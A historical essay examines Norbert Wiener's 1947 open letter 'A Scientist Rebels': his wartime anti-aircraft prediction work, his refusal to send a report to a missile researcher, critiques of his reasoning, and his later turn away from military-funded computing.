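# Norbert Wiener's "A Scientist Rebels" (1947) and its use as a precedent for AI researchers who withhold their work

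## Wiener's war work and his break with the military, 1940–1946

"A Scientist Rebels" is a short open letter by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, printed in the Atlantic Monthly in January 1947. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked Wiener for an account of his Second World War research relevant to guided missiles, and Wiener refused to send it. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the letter as a precedent for researchers who withhold results they think are dangerous. Its strength as a precedent depends partly on what Wiener was withholding and how far he had already broken with the military when he wrote it.

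Wiener (1894–1964) earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen and spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is best known to the general public for cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The subject grew out of a wartime attempt to shoot down aircraft.

### The prediction problem

In September 1940, as German aircraft were bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services. He first proposed a fast computing machine, which Bush thought too far off to matter in this war. He then briefly considered ciphers before settling on anti-aircraft fire. On 1 December 1940, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a government body Bush had founded that year to fund weapons research, gave MIT a contract for the mathematics of prediction.

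A shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach its target, the historian of science Peter Galison explains in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A gunner who aimed at the aircraft would therefore miss it. In his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) compared the task to shooting ducks on the wing, where the gunner has to judge quickly how far ahead of the bird to fire. An anti-aircraft predictor is a device that makes this judgement from the aircraft's past path. The record of that path contains errors, because radar screens flicker and human trackers wobble. The pilot may also swerve at any moment.

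Wiener's first design followed smooth curves well. But when he and Julian Bigelow, the young engineer assigned to the project, fed it a path made of two straight lines meeting at an angle, it oscillated violently at the corner every time. They concluded that the problem was inherent in prediction, because the more exactly a device follows a smooth path, the more wildly it overreacts to a rough one. Since no predictor could be perfect, they had to decide what counted as the best imperfect one, and they could make that trade-off only with statistics about how aircraft actually fly.

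In symbols, let *s*(*t*) be the aircraft's true position at time *t* and *n*(*t*) the error in observing it. The predictor receives only the noisy record *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*(*t*), up to the present moment, and returns a guess *ŝ*(*t* + *h*) at the position *h* seconds later. Wiener looked for the rule that makes

E[(*s*(*t* + *h*) − *ŝ*(*t* + *h*))²]

as small as possible, where E stands for the average over the tracks the device will meet. This is the mean square error. *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (2017) lists the conditions he attached. The statistics of path and noise must not change over time, the two must be independent of each other, and the rule must be linear, which means that it forms a weighted sum of past observations.

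Wiener judged predictions by their mean square error. Suppose that after a certain kind of approach three pilots in four fly straight on, and the fourth swerves and is 60 metres to the left when the shell arrives. If the gunner always aims straight ahead, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 60 metres, and the mean square error is 3,600 ÷ 4 = 900. If he aims 15 metres to the left, the errors are 15, 15, 15 and 45 metres, and the mean square error falls to (225 + 225 + 225 + 2,025) ÷ 4 = 675. No other aim gives a lower figure, so 15 metres to the left is the best prediction by Wiener's measure.

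Minimising the mean square error is also a poor way to aim a gun. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, points out that a shell that burst more than about ten metres from an aircraft was worthless, however large the miss. In the example, the aim with the lowest mean square error never brings down an aircraft, while the cruder aim hits three in four. Wiener later wrote that he had chosen the measure for "easy computation, if not military significance".

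Minimising the squared error was mathematically convenient. It led to an integral equation, in which the unknown is a whole function under an integral sign. Wiener could solve this equation, having already studied a closely related one with the mathematician Eberhard Hopf, and the solution could be built as a fairly simple electrical circuit. The same method also separated a signal from noise, a problem radar designers then faced.

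### A device that lost and a report that lasted

Wiener and Bigelow showed the NDRC a working predictor in July 1942. George Stibitz, the Bell Laboratories engineer who supervised the project, recalled that operating it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's work on aiming guns, wondered "whether this is a useful miracle or a useless miracle". It proved useless for gunnery. According to Galison, the machine never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, when the guns needed ten or twenty. The theory also assumed an infinitely long record of the target's past motion, but a gun crew had only a few seconds of data.

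Mindell found that, on recorded flights, Wiener's optimal method did only marginally better than a far simpler rival design by the Bell Laboratories engineer Hendrik Bode. Wiener objected that the comparison rested on two flights and asked for ten or a hundred more. But Bigelow had already decided that the method had no practical use in gunnery at that time. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943, and the Wiener–Bigelow predictor never saw combat. *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* (2016) attributes the cancellation to the device's complexity, which made it too hard to build in wartime. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, doubts that the choice between the two systems mattered much to the war, since neither could shoot down aircraft reliably until shells with radar fuses arrived in 1944.

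Wiener's mathematics survived in a report on extrapolating and smoothing "time series", his term for any run of measurements over time. He wrote it for a fee of $2,000, the smallest contract in the gun-control programme. The NDRC issued it to a restricted list of readers in February 1942, and engineers called it the "yellow peril" after its yellow cover. It was not sold publicly until 1949, but it circulated widely among those allowed to read it. Wiener recalled that designers of anti-aircraft controls and communications equipment used it freely during the war.

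Wiener's theory had disappointed the gunners, but it could still interest a missile builder because guiding a missile requires predictions over much shorter times. Nobody can correct a shell after it leaves the barrel, so the prediction has to cover the whole twenty-second flight. A guided missile changes course on the way, so its controls need continually updated estimates of position and speed for now and the next moment, drawn from noisy instruments. Wiener's method was good over such short spans. His last chapter dealt with extracting rates of change from noisy signals, which he called "of vital importance to all designers of servomechanisms", the self-correcting motors that move a gun turret or a missile's fins. Later engineers, including Rudolf Kalman and Richard Bucy, extended this line of work, which was eventually used in the navigation computers of the Apollo spacecraft. *How Large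 Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) credits Wiener with improving missile guidance during the war. That looks too early, because the wartime uses he listed were guns and communications.

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov also had the ideas, and just before the war he published a short paper on prediction in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, where anyone could read it. The paper dealt with measurements taken at separate moments and did not discuss filters or explain how to build a device. Even so, Wiener conceded that "all my really deep ideas" appeared in Kolmogorov's work before his own. By 1946 the principle was public, and many American designers had already used the restricted report containing the engineering version, so a refusal by Wiener could inconvenience a missile engineer but probably not stop one.

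### Free exchange and compartmentation

Wiener and Kolmogorov never met or corresponded. Yet Wiener wrote that for twenty or thirty years, almost as soon as one of them published on a subject, the other had a closely related paper ready. Academic science depended on this kind of open exchange. Scholars published their findings and gave more information to colleagues who requested it, without first asking what they wanted it for. Wiener called free communication, within countries and between them, "the very life of science".

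War work was compartmentalised, meaning that each person learned only what his own task required. When Wiener described his first ideas on prediction to Samuel Caldwell, who was in charge of MIT's computing machines, Caldwell immediately classified them, and Wiener could no longer discuss them freely. He found this hard. He was talkative by nature, and he admitted that the Benzedrine he took to work through the night made him worse at keeping secrets. He did exchange ideas with cleared engineers from Bell Laboratories at army bases in the south. But when he and Bigelow set off on an unauthorised tour of military sites in 1942, Weaver complained of "these two infants" and suggested filing the matter under "innocents abroad".

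Wiener accepted the restrictions as a temporary sacrifice, though he thought the authorities imposed more secrecy than was useful and sometimes hampered their own side more than the enemy. He expected scientists to return to their old custom of sharing information freely once the war ended. But when the aircraft company's request reached him in 1946, more than a year after the war, the restrictions remained. His letter contrasted them with the older custom.

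### After Hiroshima

Wiener's memoir, written ten years after his public stand, is an unreliable guide to when his mind changed. In it, he dates his first moral doubts to the autumn of 1944, when he began to worry about automatic factories and unemployment, and he recounts the missile request and the Atlantic letter before Hiroshima. In fact, the letter came after the bombing, which prompted it. The magazine printed the letter in January 1947, and its text refers to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

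Wartime records show little sign of Wiener's later rebellion. He suggested anti-aircraft shells filled with flammable gas to burn enemy planes in the air, and methods for fire-bombing forests and grain crops. Mindell found none of the later criticism of the military in Wiener's wartime writings. Nor did Wiener turn down work on the atomic bomb on principle. When the chemist Harold Urey asked for his help with separating uranium isotopes, a step in making the bomb, Wiener showed no enthusiasm but never refused outright. He said he had no special qualification for the problem and was busy with predictors.

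Wiener had fallen out with the war's scientific administrators. He resigned angrily as a consultant to MIT's radar laboratory in February 1942, and the NDRC dropped his predictor in January 1943. Mindell thinks the disappointment must have coloured his feelings about military research. Wiener's colleague and biographer Pesi Masani disagreed, because the final report to the NDRC still recommended further military work on prediction. The report is good evidence of Wiener's views in January 1943, but not of how he saw the episode later, once he had other reasons for anger.

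The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Wiener later recalled that he had hoped until the end that the bomb would not work. He was glad that the war had ended without an invasion of Japan, but disturbed that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. He thought other countries would have to build the weapon too, and that scientists would spend their lives guarding secrets under police scrutiny. Some of this is surely hindsight, since his account also mentions the Rosenberg spy case of the early 1950s, but he expressed similar concerns at the time. That autumn, according to the historian Ronald Kline in the encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*, he wrote a letter of resignation to the president of MIT. He said he meant to leave science altogether because scientists had become the armourers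 of the military and had no control over their own research.

He may never have sent it, and he stayed at MIT for the rest of his life. Kline writes that he stopped military work, while Mindell mentions piecemeal consulting for the armed services into the early 1950s, so the break was probably less complete than its reputation suggests. It was also easier in one respect, because his main war contract had ended two and a half years before Hiroshima. Still, he wanted his distance from war work on record. When Stibitz submitted the final report on his own NDRC project, he added a note that Wiener had asked not to be named in connection with any war work.

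Many other scientists were uneasy that autumn, and many were better organised than Wiener. In October 1945 the War Department released the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under military control and extended wartime secrecy into peacetime. By the end of the month, scientists from every major laboratory of the bomb project had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, describes a movement of mostly young, rank-and-file researchers, led by a few famous scientists, including Urey. They lectured, lobbied and wrote for newspapers, and they largely succeeded at home. The May–Johnson bill had effectively failed by December, and the McMahon Act, which was closer to their wishes, passed in August 1946. Their larger aim, international control of atomic energy, ended in deadlock at the United Nations.

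Wiener agreed with the core of this programme and wrote in support of it, but Triclot finds in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006) that he played no very specific part in the movement. He had not worked on the bomb and had no inside knowledge to offer Congress. The movement wanted to change who governed a field of research, so a physicist could fully support it and keep doing physics. Wiener's draft resignation had instead concerned whether he should go on supplying the work at all.

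## The letter and its argument

Wiener mostly kept his doubts of 1945 to himself. About a year later, a request for one of his wartime papers led him to argue publicly about what scientists should share and with whom.

### Who asked, and for what

The Atlantic's editor introduced the letter with a short note, which is the best evidence of who made the request. He described "a research scientist of a great aircraft corporation" who wanted the technical account of a line of wartime research, but named neither the man nor the firm. Triclot says he was a Boeing engineer but cites no source. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, wrote instead in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) that Wiener refused "an Air Force request in 1946" for a reprint.

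The editor is the most believable of the three, since he got the letter from Wiener. The letter also fits a request from a company better than one from the air force, because Wiener advised the person asking to apply to the government body that owned the paper. Wolk may have shortened the story. The Army Air Forces paid private firms to develop missiles, so a company researcher could well have been working on a military project. Boeing is plausible, but Triclot's remark is not enough to establish it. The original request may survive at MIT, which has put Wiener's *Correspondence, 1946 October-December* online.

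Wiener did not give the paper's title, but described it as one he had written for the NDRC, which the person requesting it had found was out of print. It was probably the yellow-covered report on time series, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists as NDRC Report 370, dated 1 February 1942. But in his memoir, Wiener wrote that the request was for his "newer work" and that he had replied that he was not certain he should share it. The printed letter is a much firmer refusal, and it clearly concerns a wartime paper.

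According to the memoir, Wiener showed the letter to a colleague with "a flair for journalism", who suggested sending it to the Atlantic as the basis for a longer article. The magazine ran the letter itself in its January issue.

The editor presented the letter as a protest against "indiscriminate rearmament" and called Wiener's indignation typical of many American scientists. Wiener had not mentioned rearmament, and military spending was falling sharply at the time. Stever (2002), an MIT engineer who later became chief scientist of the Air Force, puts American defence spending at $81.5 billion in 1945 and $13.1 billion in 1947 in his memoir, *In War and Peace*. It is also not clear that Wiener's response was typical. Many scientists shared his unease, but James Fenwick, a columnist for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, thought the refusal stood out. Fenwick (1947) wrote in *Pure Science*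 that most scientists seemed content to enjoy their new public esteem and higher salaries.

### The argument in order

Wiener began by telling the man who had asked for the paper that it belonged to a government organisation and that he was "at complete liberty" to apply there. The government would decide whether the man could have the paper, so Wiener had to decide only whether to supply it himself.

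Wiener then turned to the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously seeks it. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He concluded that the custom needed limits "when the scientist becomes an arbiter of life and death". A single case in which scientists' knowledge led to mass killing is enough to show that sharing is not always innocent, but it does not establish which requests a scientist should refuse.

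The armed forces had already set their own limits, which Wiener thought were bad. He wrote that if wartime compartmentation continued in peacetime, it would leave scientists with no responsibility for their work and end in "the death of science". He did not explain how, but presumably he reasoned that a chemist who knows only that he has to purify a certain metal cannot judge the weapon it will go into, so he can hardly answer for it.

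Wiener proposed to censor himself instead. He conceded that this might sound arbitrary, but declared, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." So he objected to having no say in secrecy, rather than to secrecy itself. But neither the person who had requested his work nor the public had any say in Wiener's own censorship. He trusted his judgement over the military's because of the experience of the atomic scientists, who had put "unlimited powers" into the hands of the people they least trusted. That is a good reason to want a check on the military, but a weaker one for letting each scientist decide alone. The atomic scientists' own movement had drawn a different lesson from the same experience when it campaigned for civilian control by law.

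Wiener also argued that spreading information about a weapon makes it "practically certain that that weapon will be used", and that guided missiles can only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and offer no protection to civilians at home. He did not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people, so he had to consider carefully who received his ideas. He refused to send the paper and added that he did not expect to publish future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. He said he was drawing other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make "their own independent decisions" if they faced similar requests.

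### Three separate acts

In this letter Wiener refused to supply a paper he had already written, limited what he would publish in future, and made his refusal public. These three acts differ greatly in what they could achieve, though later writers often treat them as a single act of rebellion.

Wiener acknowledged that refusing the paper achieved almost nothing in practice. The person asking for it could obtain it "with sufficient effort", so Wiener could "only protest pro forma" (for form's sake). He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an opportunity to raise the moral issue. Fenwick called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and noted that Wiener recognised this.

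Limiting future publication could have had more effect, since a government office cannot supply a result that was never written down. Wiener wrote only that he did "not expect" to publish such work, although Triclot writes that he "swears" not to. Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, describes the letter as a refusal to cooperate with the government, but Wiener was answering a company researcher, directed him to the government for the paper, and did not mention giving up government contracts or money. The evidence that Wiener turned away from military work after the war comes from his other letters and his conduct.

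Wiener also seems to have applied the limit narrowly. At about the time of the letter, he lectured on prediction theory at a Princeton conference. He admits in his memoir that he knew the material could eventually have military uses, and that he relied on "the abstractness of my presentation" and the "natural inertia" of his colleagues to prevent any immediate ones. So he shared the theory with a room of mathematicians but refused a paper on it to someone building missiles. This distinction is defensible, since the missile builder was much closer to using the theory, but it is a narrower rule than the one in the letter, which covered any work that might do damage.

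Publishing the letter had the most effect. A private letter would have reached only one man, who could get the paper anyway. Once it was in print, every scientist who might receive a similar request could read it and consider how to respond. In his memoir, Wiener credits the colleague with the idea of publishing it in the Atlantic. But unless he added the last paragraph for the magazine, it shows that he wanted other scientists to read the letter. He did not ask them to join him. He had rejected censorship imposed from above, so he could hardly impose his own answer on his colleagues. He later wrote that he might have hesitated if he had thought through how deeply publication would commit him.

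### Could missiles only kill civilians?

Wiener's description fits the German V-2 well. The V-2, the most famous guided missile in 1946, was a rocket that had struck London and Antwerp in the last year of the war. It could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city, and no defence could stop it once in flight. Wiener also wrote that such weapons would extend "the kamikaze way of fighting to whole nations", a reference to the Japanese pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships. He presumably meant that a country firing them would invite the same attacks in return and be unable to protect its own people.

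Wiener called the missile a "still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb", and secret military plans support that description. The War Department's *Installation Drawings and Data Relating to Atomic Bomb and Atomic Warhead* (1946), a letter of 12 December to the commander of the Army Air Forces, discusses atomic warheads for "controlled missiles", the same term Wiener used, and refers to a request for such information made that September. The missiles' inaccuracy also strengthened his case. Stever recalls a belief, common until 1949, that long-range missiles were not worth the investment because nobody could aim them well. A missile that might land miles from its target is of little use against a factory or an airfield, but with an atomic warhead it could still destroy a city.

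But Wiener's claim covered all guided missiles, and it was false for some of them. By March 1947, the M. W. Kellogg Company had written its fourth progress report for the Army Air Forces on a missile to be fired from one aircraft at another, *Air-to-Air Supersonic Pilotless Aircraft* (1947). The target of such a missile is an aircraft and its crew. Boeing, the firm Triclot names, was also developing a ground-launched missile to shoot down bombers.

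Wiener's failure to consider this use is surprising, because he had spent two years on the same problem. His device had failed because it had to predict a bomber's position far ahead. A missile that steers towards the bomber avoids that difficulty, and it could protect the people below. Wiener wrote that he could not "conceive a situation" in which guided missiles would have any effect other than the one he described. His correspondent had told him only that the project concerned controlled missiles, and nothing in his reply suggests that he tried to find out which kind.

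Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object even in the case of long-range missiles. They hold that the ability to retaliate protects a country's civilians, because an enemy who expects retaliation will not attack. Wolk, writing for an air force readership, credited scientists with giving the United States "the tools of strategic deterrence". Wiener thought that possessing missiles could only endanger Americans, by encouraging "tragic insolence" in the military. He asserted this without arguing for it, and a defender of the missile programme would have challenged him mainly on deterrence.

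### From possible misuse to refusal

Wiener's claim that spreading information about a weapon makes its use practically certain is also too strong. The atomic bomb is a poor example, because the United States used it while the details were still secret and did not publish its technical history of the project until six days after Hiroshima. Poison gas is a counterexample from Wiener's own memoir. Chemists in many countries knew how to make it, but he noted that international morality and policy had held the Germans back from using it against cities. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although several more have learned to build them. Hiroshima better supports his other point, that scientists who give a government a weapon cannot count on controlling its use.

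Wiener's test for future work raises another difficulty because, as he himself believed, almost any useful result *may* do damage in the wrong hands. In his introduction to a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the historian Steve Heims recounts Wiener's disagreement with the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had taught him at Cambridge. Hardy maintained in 1940 that real mathematics was harmless, and that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Wiener called this attitude "pure escapism". He pointed out that electrical engineers used number theory, and thought an effective mathematician could be as dangerous as an armourer. If he was right, a mathematician who withheld everything that might do damage would publish almost nothing.

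A workable rule would have to depend on how likely the harm is, how much good the same result could do, and whether withholding it would make any difference. Wiener did not weigh these things in the letter. If missiles could only kill civilians, there was no good use to set against the harm, which is why his mistake about defensive missiles matters so much to the argument. He had already conceded that withholding would make very little difference in this case.

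His refusal can still make sense if its purpose was to avoid taking part. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell rope to a man who plans to hang a prisoner, even if the shop next door sells it too, because he does not want to help kill the prisoner. Wiener's wording supports this reading, since he wrote that he did not "desire to participate" in bombing defenceless people and did not claim that his refusal would prevent it. But this reason applies only if the work was intended for such bombing. If the person asking was working on a missile to shoot down bombers, Wiener was refusing to help with the kind of defence he had worked on during the war.

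## Reactions in 1947 and Wiener's later position

In January 1947, the month the letter appeared, Wiener also withdrew from a conference on computing machines at Harvard because the Navy was one of its sponsors. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of its guns and ammunition, ran the meeting jointly with the university. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) gives the attendance as 336, from universities, industry and government. The attendees met from 7 to 10 January in Harvard's new Computation Laboratory, where they watched a demonstration of its Mark I calculator and saw the unfinished Mark II. Rear Admiral Joy promised scientists the use of the Navy's calculating machines on the opening day, according to *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*.

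Wiener had agreed to give a paper at the conference, which was organised by Howard Aiken, the Harvard computer designer. In his memoir, he traces his change of mind to a job offer about two weeks before the meeting. A former MIT colleague had put his name forward to lead or advise a computing project in California. The Bureau of Standards would run it, but Wiener expected the armed services to use all its capacity for years, and the post would have meant secrecy and a police examination of his opinions. He thought of the Atlantic letter and refused. He admits that he would probably have declined anyway, since he did not see himself as an administrator. But having rejected one military association, he felt he could not accept another, so he asked Aiken to release him.

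By Wiener's account, written nearly ten years later, Aiken agreed, then crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programmes that went to participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had anything to do with the letter, and he said it had. When they went to Aiken, he assumed that Wiener had plotted to turn the meeting into a scandal. Wiener insisted that he had wanted no publicity.

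Wiener objected to appearing at Harvard under the Navy's sponsorship. Nobody there had asked him for anything about missiles, and he can hardly have thought his paper dangerous, since he had been ready to deliver it. His refusal was an open act of non-cooperation with a body he distrusted, and it kept no result from anyone. Here, as with his Princeton lecture on prediction theory, he seems to have cared more about whom he was helping than about where his ideas might end up.

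### Fenwick's objections

According to *Wiener, Norbert*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine of the scientists' movement, reprinted the letter in February. In the spring, Fenwick devoted two columns to it in *Labor Action*. He called Wiener "an honest and courageous man" but did not think Wiener's position would hold up. He wrote that other critics, whom he did not name, had lower moral standards than Wiener but more consistent logic, and had already attacked the position successfully.

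Fenwick asked how Wiener could suppress only some of his results when nobody can predict which discoveries an army will want in twenty years. This is a sound objection to what the letter said about future publication. It does not apply to Wiener's refusal to provide the wartime paper, because the man who requested it was working on missiles and had told Wiener so.

Wiener had a partial answer by the end of the year, when he was writing *Cybernetics*. He proposed that he and his colleagues confine their efforts to fields such as physiology and psychology, which he thought "most remote from war and exploitation". A scientist can follow that advice without foreseeing every use of a result. An army might use research on muscle fatigue to make soldiers march further, but a scientist who studies it can be fairly confident that he is contributing less to the next war than a colleague who designs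 rocket controls.

Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose missiles that kill civilians and condone bombers that do the same, and why it was moral to kill a civilian who had been put into uniform but not his neighbour. The first question is a little unfair to Wiener's letter, in which he wanted no part in bombing defenceless people by any means, but fairer to his war record, which included proposals for setting fire to forests and crops. In his memoir, Wiener concedes that for the people killed there is very little difference between an atomic bomb and an ordinary bombardment. He thought the difference was that a great war had always needed the sustained will of millions, while atomic weapons, which cost so little for each person killed, did not. That is a good reason to fear the new weapons more, but it does not make the old ones acceptable, and it leaves Fenwick's question about the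 man in uniform unanswered.

Fenwick's third complaint was that Wiener blamed the wrong people. Scientists had told the army and navy what nuclear fission could do, and scientists, including Einstein, had got the bomb programme adopted despite the doubts of senior officers. Wiener half agreed. In his memoir he criticised the scientific administrators, who in his view wanted "to see the wheels go round" and who, after spending billions, needed a result to show Congress. He was gentler with the working scientists. The threat of Nazi Germany had brought them together, and the government ignored their qualms about using the bomb on a city. This division is too convenient, because Einstein was not an administrator and had urged the government to act before the bomb project existed. But Fenwick's point also partly helps Wiener, because if scientists could start a weapons programme, their choices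 matter and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for those choices.

Many colleagues dismissed Wiener's social concerns without arguing against them. The historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of these concerns. The typical answer, as Technology and Society quotes it, was that Wiener was a great mathematician "but he was also an eccentric".

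### Who could afford to refuse?

Fenwick called the refusal a "brave but utopian gesture", mainly because no individual could now do significant research alone, and only big business and the government could pay for laboratories. Harvard, MIT and Columbia together had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war. He concluded that only socialism could free science from military control, but his account of research funding does not depend on that conclusion.

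In October 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison told a public forum that half the papers at a recent Berkeley meeting of the American Physical Society had some support from the armed services, and that some schools drew ninety per cent of their research funds from the Navy. Robert Jungk quotes him in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. Morrison thought the situation wrong and dangerous, but he also thought a physicist would have to be "more than human" to refuse a good contract, because he needed machines that no university could afford.

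General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was more amused. He said that after about six months of freedom the scientists' "feet began to itch", and almost all of them came back to government research because it was too exciting to leave alone. Jungk disagreed, writing that most of them could have stayed away only by changing their profession. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* makes the same case about the Cold War years. It argues that if scientists refused military work in any number, they would have to leave science because there was not enough civilian research for them.

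Wiener was unusually well placed to refuse because he was a professor at MIT and, as a mathematician, needed little equipment. An experimental physicist who turned down the Navy might lose his cyclotron. Wiener's example therefore shows that a secure theorist could refuse, but it is much weaker evidence of what a young experimenter could have done.

By the summer of 1947 the argument had broadened from missiles to military funding of science in general. The Bulletin's August issue carried *Military support of American science, a danger?* under the names of the physicist Louis Ridenour and Albert Einstein. Wiener also had an article in that issue, listed by Triclot, and its title described the armed services as "not fit almoners" for science. An almoner hands out charity, so Wiener was now objecting to military grants whatever they paid for. In 1948 the Bulletin published his "A Rebellious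 Scientist After Two Years".

He kept up this complaint for the rest of his career. In a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana, reported in Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he warned that scientists' new importance to government and industry could endanger their intellectual health. Before the war, he said, the core of American science had been scholars who worked alone and shared their results voluntarily. Then, he said, the radar and atomic bomb projects recruited every available young man, many of them before they were ready to work independently.

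Few scientists followed Wiener's example. In October 1950, nine months after President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had pressed for the first atomic bomb, drafted a talk on the moral responsibility of scientists. He recalled that in 1939 he and his colleagues had not waited for the government to ask them to work on uranium. By 1950 many scientists distrusted the government, partly because it had burned Japanese cities with napalm before it used the atomic bomb. Yet Szilard judged that very few, if any, would refuse to work for the government if it asked, though they might do the work without enthusiasm.

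Szilard thought their lack of enthusiasm mattered a great deal. He was certain that 99 per cent of the ideas for the hydrogen bomb would come from the few people at Los Alamos who believed in building it. If he was right, some scientists are far harder to replace than others. A weapons laboratory might lose fifty competent physicists with little effect but stall if it lost two or three inventive ones. Wiener was one of the inventive few in prediction theory, but by 1946 he had already written down his ideas and the designers had copies.

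### From suppression to publicity

Wiener had privately considered going further than he did in the letter. According to his memoir, after Hiroshima he thought about claiming "a right of personal secrecy" to match the government's, and suppressing all his work on control and computing machines. He worried less about missiles than about the automatic factory, which he thought could cause the worst unemployment yet seen. He eventually gave up the idea because his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". Kolmogorov's independent work on prediction was good evidence for this.

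Wiener explained the decision in *Cybernetics*, published in 1948. The passage, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, gives its date as 1947, the year of the letter. He wrote that suppression could only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought it better to make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading. Some people hoped that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh the new field's contribution to concentrating power in unscrupulous hands, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

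Wiener's argument depends on two premises, that someone else would soon publish the same ideas and that this person would do it worse. He spelled out the second in his memoir, where he feared that others would say less about the social dangers. Without that premise, he could have kept quiet without leaving anyone worse off.

An arms designer could use this reasoning to argue that if he does not build the missile, a less scrupulous man will. Wiener did not accept that excuse for weapons work. The two cases differ because an author, unlike a missile designer, can include his warnings in the work itself, where readers will see them along with the ideas.

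Triclot calls the position Wiener reached "difficult, if not contradictory". Wiener believed that inventions had become the product of a whole society, but he still held individual inventors responsible for them. If an invention would have arrived without its inventor, it is unclear what the inventor is responsible for.

Within two years of the letter, Wiener published a book on control and communication that, by his own admission, helped to concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous. This certainly conflicts with what the letter said about future publication, and on any natural reading he had changed his mind.

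Wiener had not changed his mind about withholding his own labour. In the same passage of *Cybernetics* he rejected suppression and advised scientists to work in fields far from war. This also partly answers Triclot. A scientist who cannot stop an idea from spreading can still decide which projects to work on, and he is responsible for that decision even if someone else takes his place. The letter had combined withholding ideas with withholding labour, and by the end of 1947 Wiener had given up only the first.

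### The wartime report goes on sale

In 1949 the Technology Press at MIT and John Wiley and Sons, who had also brought out the American edition of *Cybernetics*, published the yellow-covered report on time series as an ordinary book. In his memoir, Wiener mentions the reprint in one sentence that begins "By the way", and he does not connect it with the letter.

He probably should have, since this was most likely the paper he had refused to send. If it was, the aircraft company's researcher could have ordered a copy in 1949.

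Wiener could have pointed out that the letter's limit on publishing covered only future work, and that selling a book to everyone is different from handing it to someone who has just explained that he is building a missile. But refusing a request loses some of its force as a protest when the writer knows that the person can get the book another way, and missile engineers were among the most obvious buyers of this one. The best argument for publication is that the same mathematics helps anyone who has to pick a signal out of noise, including telephone engineers and doctors.

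### Why he thought secrecy fails

Wiener made a broader case against secrecy in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* summarises his argument that the hardest thing to learn about a new weapon is whether it can be built at all, and that the weapon's existence reveals this. A rival who knows that it works needs far less effort to build one.

In the memoir, Wiener applied this to the atomic bomb. By using it, the United States had shown every government that the research could succeed. It had also given each of them a reason to hurry, since a country without the bomb could no longer count on its independence. Rivals were bound to push their own research and send spies, and American laws and appeals to loyalty would have no force abroad. Wiener had little patience with the officials who expected a long American monopoly. He wrote that he knew several of them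 and that they underrated foreigners, especially non-Europeans. When he published this in 1956, he already knew that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949.

He compared such secrets to military ciphers. An army in the field has ciphers meant to last an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but expects none to last for ever. He concluded that secrecy is "at once very necessary and, in the long run, quite impossible".

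The cipher comparison supports secrecy more than Wiener acknowledged. An army can rely on a cipher that takes the enemy an hour to break if the attack will be over by then. Withholding a dangerous result for two years may likewise be worthwhile if somebody uses that time to prepare. Wiener showed that a country should not stake its safety on a permanent secret, but he did not show that delay is useless.

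His point about feasibility also applies better to the bomb, which everyone could see worked, than to an unpublished theorem, which nobody else knows exists. The case against suppressing his own mathematics therefore rested almost entirely on the chance that someone else would discover the same thing.

### The work he chose instead

Wiener largely followed the advice he had given in *Cybernetics*. According to Triclot, he left computing, where most of the money came from the military or agencies close to it, and turned to designing intelligent artificial limbs for disabled people. He worked on physiology in Mexico with Arturo Rosenblueth, and developed mathematical tools for reading brain waves with scientists from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital. He also stopped accepting engineering consultancies, but for more personal reasons. He wrote that the companies wanted his name more than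 his ideas, and he compared their relays of questioners to the Inquisition. If Mindell is right that Wiener occasionally consulted for the military, he did not avoid it entirely.

Wiener had rejected suppression because it would leave cybernetics to the least responsible engineers. He does not seem to have faced a similar objection to withdrawal. A conscientious mathematician who leaves computing lets whoever remains decide, day to day, what the machines are for. Wiener could write warnings from outside, but he had given up most of his influence within the field.

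Wiener thought trade unions would be the natural audience for his warnings about automatic factories. In the mid-1940s he approached two union leaders, one of them a senior official of the typographers. They were friendly but would not pass his ideas on to their members. He thought this was because union officials came straight from the workbench and were too busy with shop-floor problems to consider the future of their trades.

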